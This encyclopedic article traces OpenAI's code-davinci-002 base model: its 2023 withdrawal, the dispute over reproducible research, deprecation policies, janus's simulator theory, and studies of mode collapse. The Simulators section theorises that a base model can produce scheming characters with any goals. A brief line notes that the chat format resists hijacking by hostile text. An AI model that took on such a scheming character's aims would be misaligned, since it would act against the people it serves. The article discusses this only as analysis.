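# code-davinci-002: OpenAI's GPT-3.5 base model, its 2023 withdrawal and the dispute over access to base models

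## What code-davinci-002 was and how OpenAI withdrew it

code-davinci-002 was a large language model that OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, opened to outside developers and researchers in 2022. OpenAI offered it free, in a limited beta, under the name Codex, which was then its brand for models that write computer code. (OpenAI has since reused the name for an unrelated coding agent.) The same model was also the starting point for the GPT-3.5 series, the family from which ChatGPT came. In March 2023 OpenAI gave users three days' notice that it would switch the model off. After protests it kept the model running for researchers whom it approved. The episode set off two arguments. One is about whether science can rest on models that a company can withdraw at will, and the other about who should be able to use a language model in its raw state.

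### Predicting text and following instructions

A language model works on tokens, which are short pieces of text, often words or parts of words. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every token that might come next. During training, the developer runs the model over a very large body of text and adjusts its parameters to make the actual next token more probable. In symbols, training minimises the sum of −log p(tᵢ | t₁ … tᵢ₋₁) over all positions i in the text. To produce writing, a program draws one token from the model's probabilities, adds it to the end of the text and runs the model again. A base model is a language model that has had only this training.

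Nothing in the procedure refers to what a user wants. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) illustrates the consequence with the prompt "Explain the moon landing to a 6 year old in a few sentences." GPT-3, the company's 2020 base model, continued with similar requests to explain gravity, relativity, the big bang and evolution. InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 with further training, began to explain that people went to the moon. The base model's response was consistent with its training, because a line like that on the web may well be part of a list of exercises, which would naturally continue with the next item. Jan Leike, who then headed alignment research at OpenAI, told Axios in *An AI to follow instructions* (2022) that predicting the next word is very different from safely doing the task a user has in mind.

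People get answers from a base model by writing a prompt that an answer would be likely to follow. They might write three questions with their answers, then add a fourth question without one. Researchers call this in-context learning, or few-shot prompting, because the model picks up the task from a few examples in the prompt. A prompt with no examples is called zero-shot.

Post-training is all the training that a developer gives a base model to make it follow instructions, converse or refuse. OpenAI used two methods that matter here, the first of which it called FeedME, short for "feedback made easy". Human workers wrote example answers to prompts and scored answers that existing models had produced. OpenAI then trained the new model to predict the text of the human-written answers and of the model outputs that scored seven out of seven. The objective is still next-token prediction, but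 on a small, carefully chosen dataset. Leike later said that the scored outputs came from a mix of previously trained models, with probably very few from base models. A FeedME model therefore learned partly by imitating models that had already had some tuning.

The second method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. People compare several outputs for the same prompt, and a separate reward model learns to predict which ones they will prefer. The language model then generates text, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm (in OpenAI's case, proximal policy optimisation) adjusts the language model's parameters to make higher-scoring outputs more likely. The model is no longer imitating a fixed set of texts. Some users of base models blamed post-training for mode collapse, in which a model produces only a few likely continuations where many are plausible.

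### The GPT-3.5 family

OpenAI explained how its models were related in a documentation page called "Model index for researchers". The page has since gone offline, and its contents are known from an archived snapshot and passages that readers copied elsewhere. Before OpenAI published it, the name GPT-3.5 was not public, so customers using text-davinci-002 could not tell that they had left the GPT-3 generation. Confusion persisted for a while afterwards. In January 2023, Machida (2023) posted *Is text-davinci-003 GPT 3.0 and different from ChatGPT, GPT-3.5?* on Microsoft's support forum, supposing that text-davinci-003 was still GPT-3. A Microsoft moderator corrected this by pasting in OpenAI's list, with code-davinci-002 at the top as "a base model". Copies of the list from after March 2023 add a fourth entry, the first version of gpt-3.5-turbo.

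| Model | Place in the series, by OpenAI's index | Training |
|---|---|---|
| code-davinci-002 | Base model | Next-token prediction on a blend of text and code from before the last quarter of 2021 |
| text-davinci-002 | Instruction-following model built on code-davinci-002 | FeedME |
| text-davinci-003 | Improvement on text-davinci-002 | RLHF |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-0301 | Improvement on text-davinci-003, optimised for chat | Method not listed |

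For several older models, OpenAI's index named the matching research paper and the number of parameters (175 billion for the original GPT-3, 12 billion for the first Codex), but it gave neither for code-davinci-002. *Language Models of Code are Few-Shot Commonsense Learners*, an October 2022 paper that used Codex, says its authors could only make educated guesses about the model's size and training data. Microsoft, which sold access to OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud service, reported in *Azure OpenAI Service deprecated models* that the training data ran to June 2021 and that a request could be up to 8,001 tokens long, nearly twice the limit of text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003.

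### One model with two reputations

OpenAI first used the name Codex for a 12-billion-parameter relative of GPT-3 that it had trained further on code and described in a July 2021 paper. It released a descendant of that model to customers as code-cushman-001. OpenAI kept the Codex name for code-davinci-002 in 2022, and its documentation described the new model as optimised for completing code. Most people encountered it as a code model. The programmer Simon Willison, writing the day after the withdrawal notice, called it a version of GPT-3 fine-tuned for code that people were using "for all sorts of other purposes" (Willison, in *OpenAI to discontinue support for the Codex API*).

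OpenAI's index instead describes code-davinci-002 as a base model, "so good for pure code-completion tasks". On this account, the model suited code because it was a base model, which can continue a half-written program without having learned to take instructions. It could also continue a half-written poem or fill in the last answer in a list of worked sums, so nothing confined it to code.

People also used the model for work other than programming. *Language Models of Code are Few-Shot Commonsense Learners* (2022) applied Codex to commonsense reasoning, and noted that the model was free for research as of June 2022 but that it was uncertain whether this would last. Hachette Australia's catalogue page *code-davinci-002* lists the model as an author, and a journalist, a humorist and a farm owner as its editors.

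Fu, Peng and Khot made the best-known case for the model's general ability in *How Does ChatGPT Obtain its Ability?*, which they wrote at the Allen Institute for AI and released on 11 December 2022. They judged code-davinci-002 to be probably the most capable GPT-3.5 model for natural language, ahead of both text-davinci models despite its name. It did better than text-davinci-002 when the prompt contained examples (few-shot), but worse when it didn't (zero-shot). They thought instruction tuning had traded few-shot ability for zero-shot ability, probably as a side effect. In their view, text-davinci-003 had recovered some of the few-shot ability, while ChatGPT had given up nearly all of it in exchange for keeping track of a conversation. They also reported that code-davinci-002, when prompted with long worked solutions, had the best results at the time on GSM8K, a standard set of school mathematics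 problems.

The evidence for these comparisons is uneven. Fu and colleagues based the claim about benchmarks on published results from their own group and others. They said their comparisons of text-davinci-002 with text-davinci-003 and ChatGPT, which were both only weeks old, and of those two newer models with each other, drew on the community's collective experience rather than strict statistics.

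Fu and colleagues also thought it very likely that OpenAI had tuned code-davinci-002 on instructions after training it on text and code, although elsewhere in the same post they call it the base model for text-davinci-002. The two statements are compatible if "base" means only the model from which another was made. They inferred the instruction tuning from the abilities of earlier models. Code-cushman-001 could reason but was weak on ordinary text, while text-davinci-001, which had instruction tuning, handled ordinary text well but was weak at reasoning. Code-davinci-002 could do both, so it looked like the first model to combine training on code with instruction tuning. But a larger model trained on more text and more code might do both without instruction tuning. Fu and colleagues themselves argued that code-davinci-002 probably did not descend from the original GPT-3, since its data was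 newer and its context window much longer.

OpenAI's labels suggest that code-davinci-002 was a base model in the strict sense. The company called it a base model in the index, and in July 2023 grouped it with its other base models, separately from the instruction-following ones. In its documentation for a later model, *davinci-002*, OpenAI describes base models in general as "not trained with instruction following". This is reasonably good evidence, but it relies on the company's word about a training run it never described in detail.

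### Three days' notice

OpenAI considers a model deprecated from the day it announces the model's retirement, and the shutdown date is the day the model stops answering requests. OpenAI's *Deprecations* page dates the notice for code-davinci-002 to Monday 20 March 2023 and its shutdown to Thursday 23 March.

Customers learned of this by email, and one of them copied the text into a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *Who is still using Codex?* OpenAI wrote that it would end support for four models: code-davinci-002, its predecessor code-davinci-001, and two smaller models with the name code-cushman. The company gave two reasons. Its newest GPT-3.5 models had advanced at coding tasks, and dropping Codex would let it invest more in its latest and most capable models. It acknowledged that the change "may be temporarily inconvenient" and told everyone to move to GPT-3.5-Turbo. (The deprecations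 page has since come to show GPT-4o as the recommended replacement. GPT-4o did not exist until 2024, so OpenAI must have edited the entry later.)

In its email, OpenAI treated Codex purely as a coding product. Its advice to switch to GPT-3.5-Turbo was defensible for coding, since that model was cheap and many users found that it wrote decent code. But for anyone who wanted a base model, it meant replacing code-davinci-002 with a heavily tuned descendant.

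Many of the complaints in the forum thread were practical. One developer's prompts ran to more than 5,000 tokens, but the replacement, GPT-3.5-Turbo, accepted only 4,096. Another relied on a mode that fills gaps in the middle of existing code and saw no equivalent in the chat format the new model required. A third had built a product around prompts that suited Codex and found the newer model "too much fine-tuned" for a different purpose. Others were less troubled. One said chat models could be made to return bare code with little effort, and mainly asked for a longer timeline because a production system still ran on Codex.

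Researchers protested on Twitter. jkronand (2023) had been preparing a tutorial that worked through a year of papers on prompting and their results on GSM8K. The whole tutorial used code-davinci-002, as did most of the papers. *OpenAI's policies hinder reproducible research on language models*, a commentary from the same week, reported that about a hundred academic papers had used Codex. Willison worried that three days' notice would shake developers' confidence in OpenAI just as rivals and open-source alternatives were gaining ground.

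OpenAI quickly reversed part of its decision. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote on Twitter, "We didn't realize how much people liked this model", and said the company would continue to support it for researchers. The Decoder's *OpenAI kills its Codex code model, recommends GPT3.5 instead* (2023) added the statement as an update to its report of the closure. It also reports the defence from OpenAI's spokesperson, Logan Kilpatrick, that Codex had only ever been a free and limited beta. Altman did not say who counted as a researcher. Access turned out to be through OpenAI's Researcher Access Program, to which people applied through a form.

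As *OpenAI's policies hinder reproducible research on language models* points out, OpenAI decided who got access and published neither its criteria nor the likely wait. It promised the model only "for a limited period of time", without saying how long. Everyone else lost access, and users whose software still called code-davinci-002 got an error saying the model did not exist. On the developer forum, other users told them to switch to gpt-3.5-turbo.

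### A second shutdown date

The model kept running after the first shutdown date. Ten weeks later, on 2 June 2023, it failed for fifteen minutes in the afternoon, Pacific time. OpenAI posted a public notice, *Outage on code-davinci-002* (2023), and then reported that the model had recovered.

OpenAI's official record shows that it retired code-davinci-002 twice, first as a Codex product and then as a base model. On 6 July 2023, in *GPT-4 API general availability*, OpenAI announced that it would close most of its older text-completion models on 4 January 2024. It explained that chat requests now made up 97% of the use of its GPT models through the API, the interface by which outside software calls them. OpenAI also believed that the more structured chat format often gave better results and made it harder for hostile text to hijack a model, and it wanted to free computing capacity. The announcement's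 table of retiring models omits code-davinci-002, but the OpenAI deprecations page lists it under "Base GPT models", with the same notice and shutdown dates as the rest.

Of the five base models in the July entry, code-davinci-002 was the only one for which OpenAI did not recommend another base model as a replacement. It recommended gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, which OpenAI said it had trained in much the same way as text-davinci-003. The other four were the original GPT-3 base models, and for those it recommended two newer base models, babbage-002 and davinci-002.

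Microsoft deprecated its Azure copy of code-davinci-002 on the same day, 6 July 2023, and barred new deployments. Existing deployments were due to stop returning valid responses after 14 June 2024, according to one version of Microsoft's page, or 5 July 2024, according to another. Either way, customers who had one could expect to use the model for more than a year after OpenAI had closed it to the public.

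How long approved researchers kept their access is less clear. The public had already lost the model in March, so the 4 January 2024 date in the July entry probably applied to the remaining researchers, which would make the reprieve a little over nine months. But the entry does not mention researchers, and some may have lost the model sooner or kept it longer. OpenAI does not appear to have said how many researchers it admitted.

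Access was not limited to the people OpenAI had approved. An undated post on GreaterWrong, a site that mirrors discussion forums such as LessWrong, invited people working on AI safety or creative writing to apply to use code-davinci-002 through an intermediary. The post mentions davinci-002 as publicly available, so it dates from the summer of 2023 or later. OpenAI's Researcher Access Program has outlasted the model, but its page now offers up to $1,000 in credits that researchers can spend only on models already open to the public.

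## The objection from reproducible research and OpenAI's defence

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton University, made the main scientific case against the withdrawal in *OpenAI's policies hinder reproducible research on language models*. They wrote it after OpenAI offered to keep the model available to approved researchers, so they were objecting to that compromise as well as the original plan.

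Kapoor and Narayanan argued that checking a result requires the exact model that produced it, because small changes in a model can have large effects on results. If a second team repeats an experiment on a newer model and gets a lower score, it can't tell whether the first team made a mistake or the two models simply differ. OpenAI had never released Codex for download, so if it stopped running the model, independent researchers could neither verify the published work nor build on it. Kapoor and Narayanan expected the same problem with newer models, because OpenAI kept fixed versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for only three months, and called the prospects for reproducible research on those models "dim-to-nonexistent".

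Microsoft still offered a copy of the model on Azure, so the premise that only OpenAI could supply it was not quite true. A research group that lost access in March 2023 might have been able to use that copy, assuming it behaved the same way. But Microsoft could withdraw its copy too, and later set a date for doing so. The claim that outsiders could no longer check these papers was premature in March 2023, but probably correct from the summer of 2024.

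*Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance in Empirical Software Engineering* (Angermeir, Amougou and colleagues, 2025) quotes a standard distinction from the Association for Computing Machinery. A result is reproducible if another team can obtain it with the original materials and set-up, and replicable if another team can obtain it with its own. Withdrawing a model prevents reproduction but still allows replication. Kapoor and Narayanan's worry applies when the replication fails, but a successful replication can be better evidence than a reproduction, since a method that works on several models is more useful than one that works on a single model.

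### Counting the papers

Kapoor and Narayanan got their figure of about a hundred papers by searching arXiv, where many computer scientists post their papers, for computer science abstracts written after August 2021 that contained the word "Codex". The search returned 96. They thought this was probably too low because it left out unfinished work and papers not posted on arXiv. In their next paragraph they wrote of "hundreds" of papers, which the search alone does not support.

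The search also missed papers that named the model differently. *Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Zhou, Schärli and colleagues, 2022) uses the name "GPT-3 code-davinci-002" in its abstract, without the word Codex. The search would also have missed any paper that named the model only in its main text.

Other errors inflate the count. The search period begins before OpenAI opened code-davinci-002 to outsiders in 2022, so the earliest results must have used older Codex models or only discussed them. Searching abstracts for a word also can't distinguish papers that ran experiments on Codex from papers that mention it in passing. Including the older models was reasonable for Kapoor and Narayanan's purpose, since OpenAI was withdrawing four Codex models at once. But 96 is not a count of papers that used code-davinci-002, and nobody seems to have published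 one. The true number was probably at least in the dozens and may have been in the hundreds.

### What the papers measured

Much of this work compared ways of prompting the same model. The usual baseline was chain-of-thought prompting, in which each example in the prompt includes worked steps as well as an answer.

Zhou and colleagues worked at Google, which had large language models of its own, but they reported their main results on OpenAI's. In their method, least-to-most prompting, the first prompt contains examples of breaking a problem into simpler ones, and the model does the same for a new problem. The model then solves the simpler problems in order, and each answer goes into the prompt for the next. They tested this on SCAN, a benchmark in which a system translates commands such as "look thrice after jump" into actions (one jump, then three looks). In the hardest version, the test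 commands need longer series of actions than the training examples. Specialised systems had trained on more than 15,000 examples to solve SCAN, whereas Zhou and colleagues used 14 examples of translation and eight of breaking up a command.

In *PAL*, Gao, Madaan and colleagues (2022) had the model write a short Python program in place of worked steps, then ran the program in a Python interpreter to get the answer. They tested this on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and on a harder version in which they replaced one number in each question with a random number of up to seven digits. They also used tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of 23 kinds of reasoning problem, such as counting the objects of a given type in a list.

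| Task | Answer only | Chain of thought | New method |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCAN, longer commands | 16.7 | 16.2 | 99.7 (least-to-most) |
| Joining the last letters of 12 words | 0.0 | 31.8 | 74.0 (least-to-most) |
| GSM8K | 19.7 | 65.6 | 72.0 (PAL) |
| GSM8K with large numbers | 5.0 | 23.1 | 61.2 (PAL) |
| Counting objects | 37.6 | 73.0 | 96.7 (PAL) |

All the figures are percentages of problems that code-davinci-002 solved. Google's much larger PaLM model, with 540 billion parameters, solved 56.9% of GSM8K with chain-of-thought prompting, so PAL's score was then a record. When Gao and colleagues made the model work out the result of its own program, the score on GSM8K fell to 23.2%, which suggests that most of the benefit came from having the interpreter do the calculation.

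Both teams also tried other models. PAL's relative advantage over chain-of-thought prompting was similar on two older Codex models, and PAL did almost as well with text-davinci-003 as with code-davinci-002. On text-davinci-001, which was weak at code, PAL did worse than chain-of-thought prompting. Least-to-most prompting solved 76% of the SCAN commands on text-davinci-002, where chain-of-thought prompting solved none, though that test used only 100 commands. Both methods therefore worked on other models, but how much they helped depended heavily on the model. These comparisons can no longer be rerun, because OpenAI has closed the other models too.

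### Rerunning the experiments on GPT-3.5-Turbo

Putting the same questions to GPT-3.5-Turbo, the replacement OpenAI recommended, would be a different experiment. The comparisons above need a condition in which the model answers without showing any working. If the examples in its prompt showed no working, code-davinci-002 would show none either, but chat models often write out their working unasked. According to *To CoT or not to CoT* (2024), developers now build chain-of-thought reasoning into models during post-training, and systems like ChatGPT use it by default on reasoning problems. *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve* (2026) says the same of recent instruction-tuned models, and adds that worked examples in the prompt may conflict with the way a model already reasons.

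On GPT-3.5-Turbo, the gap between answer-only and chain-of-thought prompting might shrink because post-training had already taught the model to reason step by step without being prompted. The size of the gap would therefore not show whether the 2022 measurements were correct. A researcher could try to make the chat model answer without showing any working, but its score would then depend partly on how well it followed an unusual format.

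The two models also had different strengths. *Chain-of-Thought Hub* (Fu, Ou and colleagues, 2023) lists GPT-3.5-Turbo as better than code-davinci-002 on GSM8K (74.9% against 66.6%) but worse on BIG-Bench Hard (70.1% against 73.7%). Fu and colleagues ran GPT-3.5-Turbo themselves but took code-davinci-002's scores from earlier papers, so a gap of three or four points is weak evidence of a difference. Their GSM8K figure for code-davinci-002 is itself a point higher than the chain-of-thought score in *PAL*. The prompts may account for that, which would be easy to check if the model were still available.

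Testing an old method on a new model does show whether the method still helps, which many people care about more. Someone replying to jkronand's protest argued along these lines, accepting the concern about archiving but warning against "over-investment" in studying particular models while the state of the art keeps moving. This is a fair point about how researchers should spend their time, but it does less to answer Kapoor and Narayanan, who wanted outsiders to be able to find errors in work that others were already citing.

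### A free beta

Logan Kilpatrick of OpenAI called Codex a free and limited beta and said it had come "with heavy rate limits from the get go". The Decoder also quotes him as saying that Codex was not one of "our actual widely available models".

This defence has considerable merit. A beta label warns users that a service may change or end. Researchers paid nothing for code-davinci-002, while OpenAI charged $20 per million tokens for text-davinci-003, so they had many months of free experiments on a model that few universities could have trained. For programming, switching to GPT-3.5-Turbo made little difference to accuracy. By Fu, Ou and colleagues' figures, it solved 48.1% of the Python problems in HumanEval, a standard coding test, compared with 47.0% for code-davinci-002. Keeping old models running also costs money. In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), OpenAI's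 competitor Anthropic gives this as the reason it retires its own models, and estimates that cost and complexity grow roughly in line with the number of models it serves.

Some people blamed the researchers. One sarcastically asked jkronand who could have foreseen the closure of a "third party closed source API", and said academics should use open-source software. Kapoor and Narayanan partly agreed, urging caution about closed models and suggesting open ones such as BLOOM. But in 2022 and early 2023, researchers who followed this advice would have had to use much weaker models. Fu, Ou and colleagues considered Meta's LLaMA 65B the strongest open model as late as May 2023. It solved 50.9% of GSM8K and 23.7% of HumanEval, a coding test on which code-davinci-002 scored twice as high. A study like *PAL*, whose method failed on a model that was weak at code, might have found no benefit from the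 method.

Researchers also created obstacles to reproducing their own work. Angermeir and colleagues examined 85 papers about language models from two software engineering conferences in 2024. Of these, 69 used OpenAI's models, and only 18 of the 69 seemed to come with complete code and data. Thirteen of the 18 turned out to be too incomplete to run. The team reran the other five and could not fully reproduce any of them, though two seemed partly reproducible. Most of the 69 papers therefore could not be tested, whichever model they used, because their code or data was incomplete. The sample covers one field in one year, but it suggests that keeping code-davinci-002 running would have solved only part of the problem.

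### Notice and approval

The defence explains why OpenAI owed Codex users less than it owed paying customers, but not why they got only three days' notice. Kapoor and Narayanan pointed out that software companies usually give months or even years. Developers complained as well as academics, and many of the complaints were about what OpenAI might close next. Kevin Fischer, whose tweet The Decoder reprinted, wrote that building on OpenAI "seems pretty risky". In the forum thread *Who is still using Codex?*, a developer who was fine-tuning curie, one of the smaller GPT-3 models, asked what would happen if OpenAI ended that service in a few months. The developer had just joined the waiting list for Anthropic's Claude. Less than four months later, OpenAI announced curie's retirement, this time with six months' notice.

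Altman's offer to researchers removed the immediate deadline for anyone OpenAI approved. But Kapoor and Narayanan objected that OpenAI hadn't disclosed its criteria or specified the time limit. These objections mattered because the most valuable check on a result often comes from someone with no stake in it, perhaps years later. OpenAI could refuse that person access, or might have closed the model by then. There is no sign that OpenAI used the form to keep critics out, but it didn't publish enough about its decisions for anyone to be sure.

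As of late 2026, OpenAI's published policy promises at least six months' notice before it retires generally available models and at least three months for specialised variants. Preview models may get much less, "such as 2 weeks". No category mentions a free beta, and by Kilpatrick's description code-davinci-002 was not generally available. It might have qualified for three months as a specialised variant, since OpenAI's examples of these include its current Codex models. The preview category seems closer, because OpenAI warns customers not to rely on previews for critical work, and Kilpatrick likewise said that Codex had only been a beta. If code-davinci-002 had counted as a preview, its users would have had about two weeks' notice, and even that would not have been guaranteed.

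In practice OpenAI has not followed these categories closely. It gave three months' notice for the preview of GPT-4.5 in 2025. It has also given three months' notice, from 14 October 2026 to 14 January 2027, for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which look like generally available models and so should have had six. OpenAI (2026) announced on 29 January that it would remove GPT-4o from the ChatGPT app on 13 February, which gave users there about two weeks.

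Longer notice has not stopped the complaints. In *Deprecation notice* (2026), a forum thread about shutdowns OpenAI had announced three to six months ahead, one developer called the schedule "super fast" and talked about moving to Mistral, Chinese or open-source models. Six months is usually enough time to change suppliers, but it does little for someone who wants to check a 2022 result in 2026. The models OpenAI recommended as replacements for code-davinci-002 are also gone. It scheduled gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct to close on 28 September 2026, and GPT-3.5-Turbo closed on 23 October, according to endoflife.date, a site that tracks when software loses support.

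### Preserving a model and giving access to it

In November 2025 Anthropic promised to keep the weights (numerical parameters) of every model it releases publicly or uses heavily within the company, for at least as long as Anthropic exists. Among other reasons, it said that retiring models prevents research on them and is a loss to users attached to them, and it raised more speculative concerns about the models' own welfare.

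Storing a model's weights costs little, but providing access is expensive because the company has to load them onto suitable hardware and answer requests. If nobody outside the company can run a preserved model, papers about it are as hard to check as if it had been deleted, although the company could still provide access later. In *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz praised Anthropic's promise as going beyond anything he had seen from other laboratories, but thought practical access to old models still had to be worked out.

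Anthropic has since kept one retired model available. Paying subscribers can still use Claude Opus 3, which the company retired on 5 January 2026, and outside developers can request access. Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* says the company intends to grant those requests liberally, but does not commit to doing the same for every later model. OpenAI does not appear to have said whether it still has the weights of code-davinci-002, so people outside the company don't know whether anyone could ever rerun the 2022 experiments.

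## Why janus and others valued an untuned model

The prompting researchers needed code-davinci-002 because they had run their experiments on it. Other users wanted it because it was a base model, and stronger than the original GPT-3 base models that OpenAI also offered. Perhaps the best known of them wrote under the pseudonym janus and worked at Conjecture, a start-up researching AI alignment (how to make AI systems do what people intend). After hundreds of hours with GPT-3, janus had concluded that researchers misunderstood what kind of thing a base model is.

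### The simulator and its characters

Janus argued in the 2022 essay *Simulators* that predicting a text well requires picking up on whatever produced it. A model will probably continue the first half of a furious letter in the same furious tone, and a computer's log with another log entry. The text continues as though the implied writer, conversation or machine were carrying on. Janus called the model a simulator and the characters and processes in its text simulacra.

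The main analogy compares a base model to the laws of physics. Nobody blames those laws when a student gets an exam question wrong. Janus argued that a base model's wrong answer likewise reflects the character that the prompt produced, and that a different prompt might produce a character who gets it right. The *preface to simulacra and simulation selections from the work*, which a former housemate wrote for a collection of janus's posts, reports that GPT-3 sorted lists of numbers better when the prompt looked like a tutorial on Python's sorting function. On this view, a benchmark score only sets a lower limit on what a base model can do.

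Janus applied the same distinction to goals. A base model can produce a scheming character without sharing the character's aims, since it will as readily produce the character's opponent or end the scene. *Simulators* calls the general claim the prediction orthogonality thesis, which holds that a model trained to predict can simulate agents with any goals, and with any level of skill up to the limit of its own power. Janus also argued that, even if accurate prediction counts as a goal of the model's own, training gives it no incentive to steer towards text that is easy to predict, because during training it assigns probabilities to existing text and its outputs never affect what it has to predict next.

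This is why janus thought the untuned model was the one to study. Post-training rewards one stable character, so someone who studies only a chatbot can't easily tell which of its habits come from prediction and which from tuning. With a base model, a researcher can change the character while keeping the model fixed. The preface adds that chatbots still get most of their knowledge from pretraining, the stage that produces the base model.

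The theory assumes that training a model on prediction produces one that only predicts, which janus listed as an open question. Janus also noted that a page of text leaves out most of what determined the next word, so a model could learn rules that fit its training data but fail on unusual prompts. A reader of a related post objected that chess programs also generate huge trees of possible futures, and suspected that the idea seemed profound mainly because people read so much into text. The theory is most useful as a warning against treating one output as the model's settled opinion, and much less useful for predicting which character a particular prompt will produce.

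### A round of work in Loom

Janus built a program called Loom for exploring these possibilities. The user writes a prompt and asks for several continuations, perhaps four of 100 tokens each. The user reads them and picks one, or keeps only the first half of one. Loom adds the chosen text to the prompt and requests four more continuations, so the user doesn't have to write anything after the opening prompt. Loom keeps the rejected continuations in a branching tree, so the user can go back and follow a different path.

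Reynolds and McDonell (2021) described an interface of this kind for GPT-3 in *Multiversal views on language models*. They pointed out that branching at regular intervals is wasteful, because a model sometimes gives one token a probability above 99%, and forcing a different token there produces nonsense. They instead sampled different tokens until the combined probability passed a threshold, which creates more branches where the text has more plausible continuations. Five test users had written the equivalent of thousands of pages, and three reported a new sense of creative freedom. This is encouraging but weak evidence, since the group was tiny and the designers were reporting on their own tool.

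### Measuring mode collapse

Loom is useful only if the continuations differ, so mode collapse mattered a lot to its users. Entropy measures how widely a model spreads probability across continuations. It equals −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ bits, where pᵢ is the probability of the i-th continuation.

Suppose a story could continue in four ways. If each has a probability of 0.25, the entropy is 2 bits. If the probabilities are 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01, it is about 0.24 bits. In the second case, four samples will all be the same about 89% of the time, leaving the Loom user nothing to choose between.

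Janus tried to remedy this in text-davinci-002 by raising the temperature, which flattens the probabilities before sampling. At temperature T, each probability p becomes proportional to p^(1/T). A temperature of 1.4 changed little, and at 1.9 the text soon became incoherent.

Suppose the vocabulary also contains 50,000 nonsensical tokens, each with a probability of one in a hundred million, so that together they have a 0.05% chance of appearing. At a temperature of 2, the probability of each of the three neglected continuations rises from 1% to about 1.6%, but the combined probability of the nonsensical tokens rises to about 80%.

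### Janus's experiments

In a post from late 2022, janus mainly compared text-davinci-002 with davinci, the original GPT-3 base model. When asked for a random integer between 0 and 100, davinci spread its probabilities fairly evenly, slightly favouring 42, while text-davinci-002 strongly favoured 97. Rewording the request could change the favoured number. In *Janus' GPT Wrangling*, a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander reports a version in which the tuned model gave 63 a 36% probability. When janus asked for the roll of a fair die, text-davinci-002 put most of its probability on six.

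The format of the prompt also mattered. When janus wrote the prompt to look like a Python interpreter session, text-davinci-002's random numbers were fairly evenly distributed, more so than davinci's but less so than code-davinci-002's. Training had evidently not destroyed text-davinci-002's ability to spread probability evenly.

Another prompt was the question "Are bugs real?" Davinci's responses varied widely. Text-davinci-002 repeatedly answered that there was no one answer, often with more than 99% probability on each token. Janus then rewrote part of the response and let the model continue. Even after janus inserted a strange sentence about people mistaking shadows for substance, the model ended with the same line, word for word, about individuals deciding for themselves. Janus called such endpoints attractors.

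A reader who measured the responses found the effect weaker than the post implied. Only about 36% began in the evasive way, and when asked to answer clearly and concisely, the model gave a straight answer more than 95% of the time.

The choice of models was a more serious weakness. Text-davinci-002 was built from code-davinci-002, not davinci, so differences between davinci and text-davinci-002 could come from the base model rather than the tuning. Janus acknowledged this in a footnote, adding that code-davinci-002's random numbers were usually very similar to davinci's. That makes tuning the more likely explanation for the difference in random numbers, but the other experiments lack a similar check.

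### Was RLHF to blame?

Janus's original title for the post named RLHF as the cause. text-davinci-002 turned out to have been trained with FeedME, not RLHF, so Janus changed the title, added a correction and apologised for helping to spread the mistake. The observations still held, but as evidence about supervised fine-tuning. RLHF might still have contributed indirectly, because OpenAI did not say how it had trained the models whose outputs FeedME used.

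In early 2023 another researcher at Conjecture compared code-davinci-002 and text-davinci-002 with text-davinci-003, which, unlike the other two, was trained with RLHF. The fixation on 97 did not appear in text-davinci-003. Across four prompts for random numbers, the base model did not have consistently higher entropy than the tuned models, and on another prompt it had the lowest entropy of the three. The researcher concluded that RLHF did not seem to cause more mode collapse than ordinary fine-tuning.

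A plausible reason is that RLHF can push a model to concentrate on the outputs with the highest rewards. It usually maximises the expected reward minus β × KL, where KL measures how far the tuned model's probabilities have moved from the starting model's, and β sets the size of the penalty. Ordinary fine-tuning usually has no such penalty, but if β is small, concentrating on those outputs is still the best strategy under RLHF.

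The comparison covered only a few prompts, nearly all of them about numbers. Readers also objected that measuring entropy one token at a time can miss a collapse in longer texts. For example, a model that OpenAI over-trained to produce positive text kept ending its stories at wedding parties, but its wording before those endings might still have varied widely. One reader found text-davinci-003 much narrower than text-davinci-002 at poetry. So the experiment is decent evidence that RLHF wasn't specially responsible for the odd random numbers, but it doesn't settle the question for stories or poems.

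There is also a good case that users often want narrowing. Another reader pointed out that OpenAI meant text-davinci-002 to do what the user asked as well as possible, rather than sample from possible worlds. A model that gives a claim an 80% chance of being true should say "probably" every time, rather than "yes" in 80% of conversations and "no" in the rest. This defence works well for factual questions but badly for requests such as a random number or several story ideas, where one best answer is of little use. The same reader thought OpenAI should offer both kinds of model.

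Standard RLHF scores each output separately, so it cannot reward variety across conversations. If one joke scores slightly higher than the others, the model earns the most reward by telling it every time. In 2023, researchers collected 1,008 jokes from ChatGPT and found that more than 90% were the same 25 jokes.

### Later evidence on narrowing

*Detecting Mode Collapse in Language Models via Narration* (2024) examined 4,374 stories that three OpenAI models wrote when asked for a story by a particular kind of person, such as an American man. It found that successive versions of GPT-3 were less able to write as different authors. But all three models had already been post-trained, so the study compares earlier tuning with later tuning and doesn't include a base model such as code-davinci-002.

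*Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (West and Potts, 2025) made a cleaner comparison, between Meta's Llama 3.1 base model in two sizes and four tuned versions of each. When asked for a random integer from 0 to 10, the tuned models strongly favoured 7, and their answers were roughly ten or more times further from an even spread than the base model's. The base model also slightly favoured 7, so tuning may have exaggerated an existing bias.

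West and Potts also had the models play hide-and-seek against a program that had access to their probabilities and searched the most likely spot. A perfectly random player would win about 85% of rounds. The larger base model won 75.5%, while Meta's own tuned version won 31.0%.

In the poetry comparison, people judged poems by the larger base model and two of its tuned versions. The base model produced the most original poem on all four topics, the most preferred poem on only one, and the most pleasant poem on none. Its typical poem ranked about tenth or eleventh out of 15 on preference. Four topics and five poems per model are a small sample, but the pattern fits base-model users' descriptions of many poor outputs and a few striking ones.

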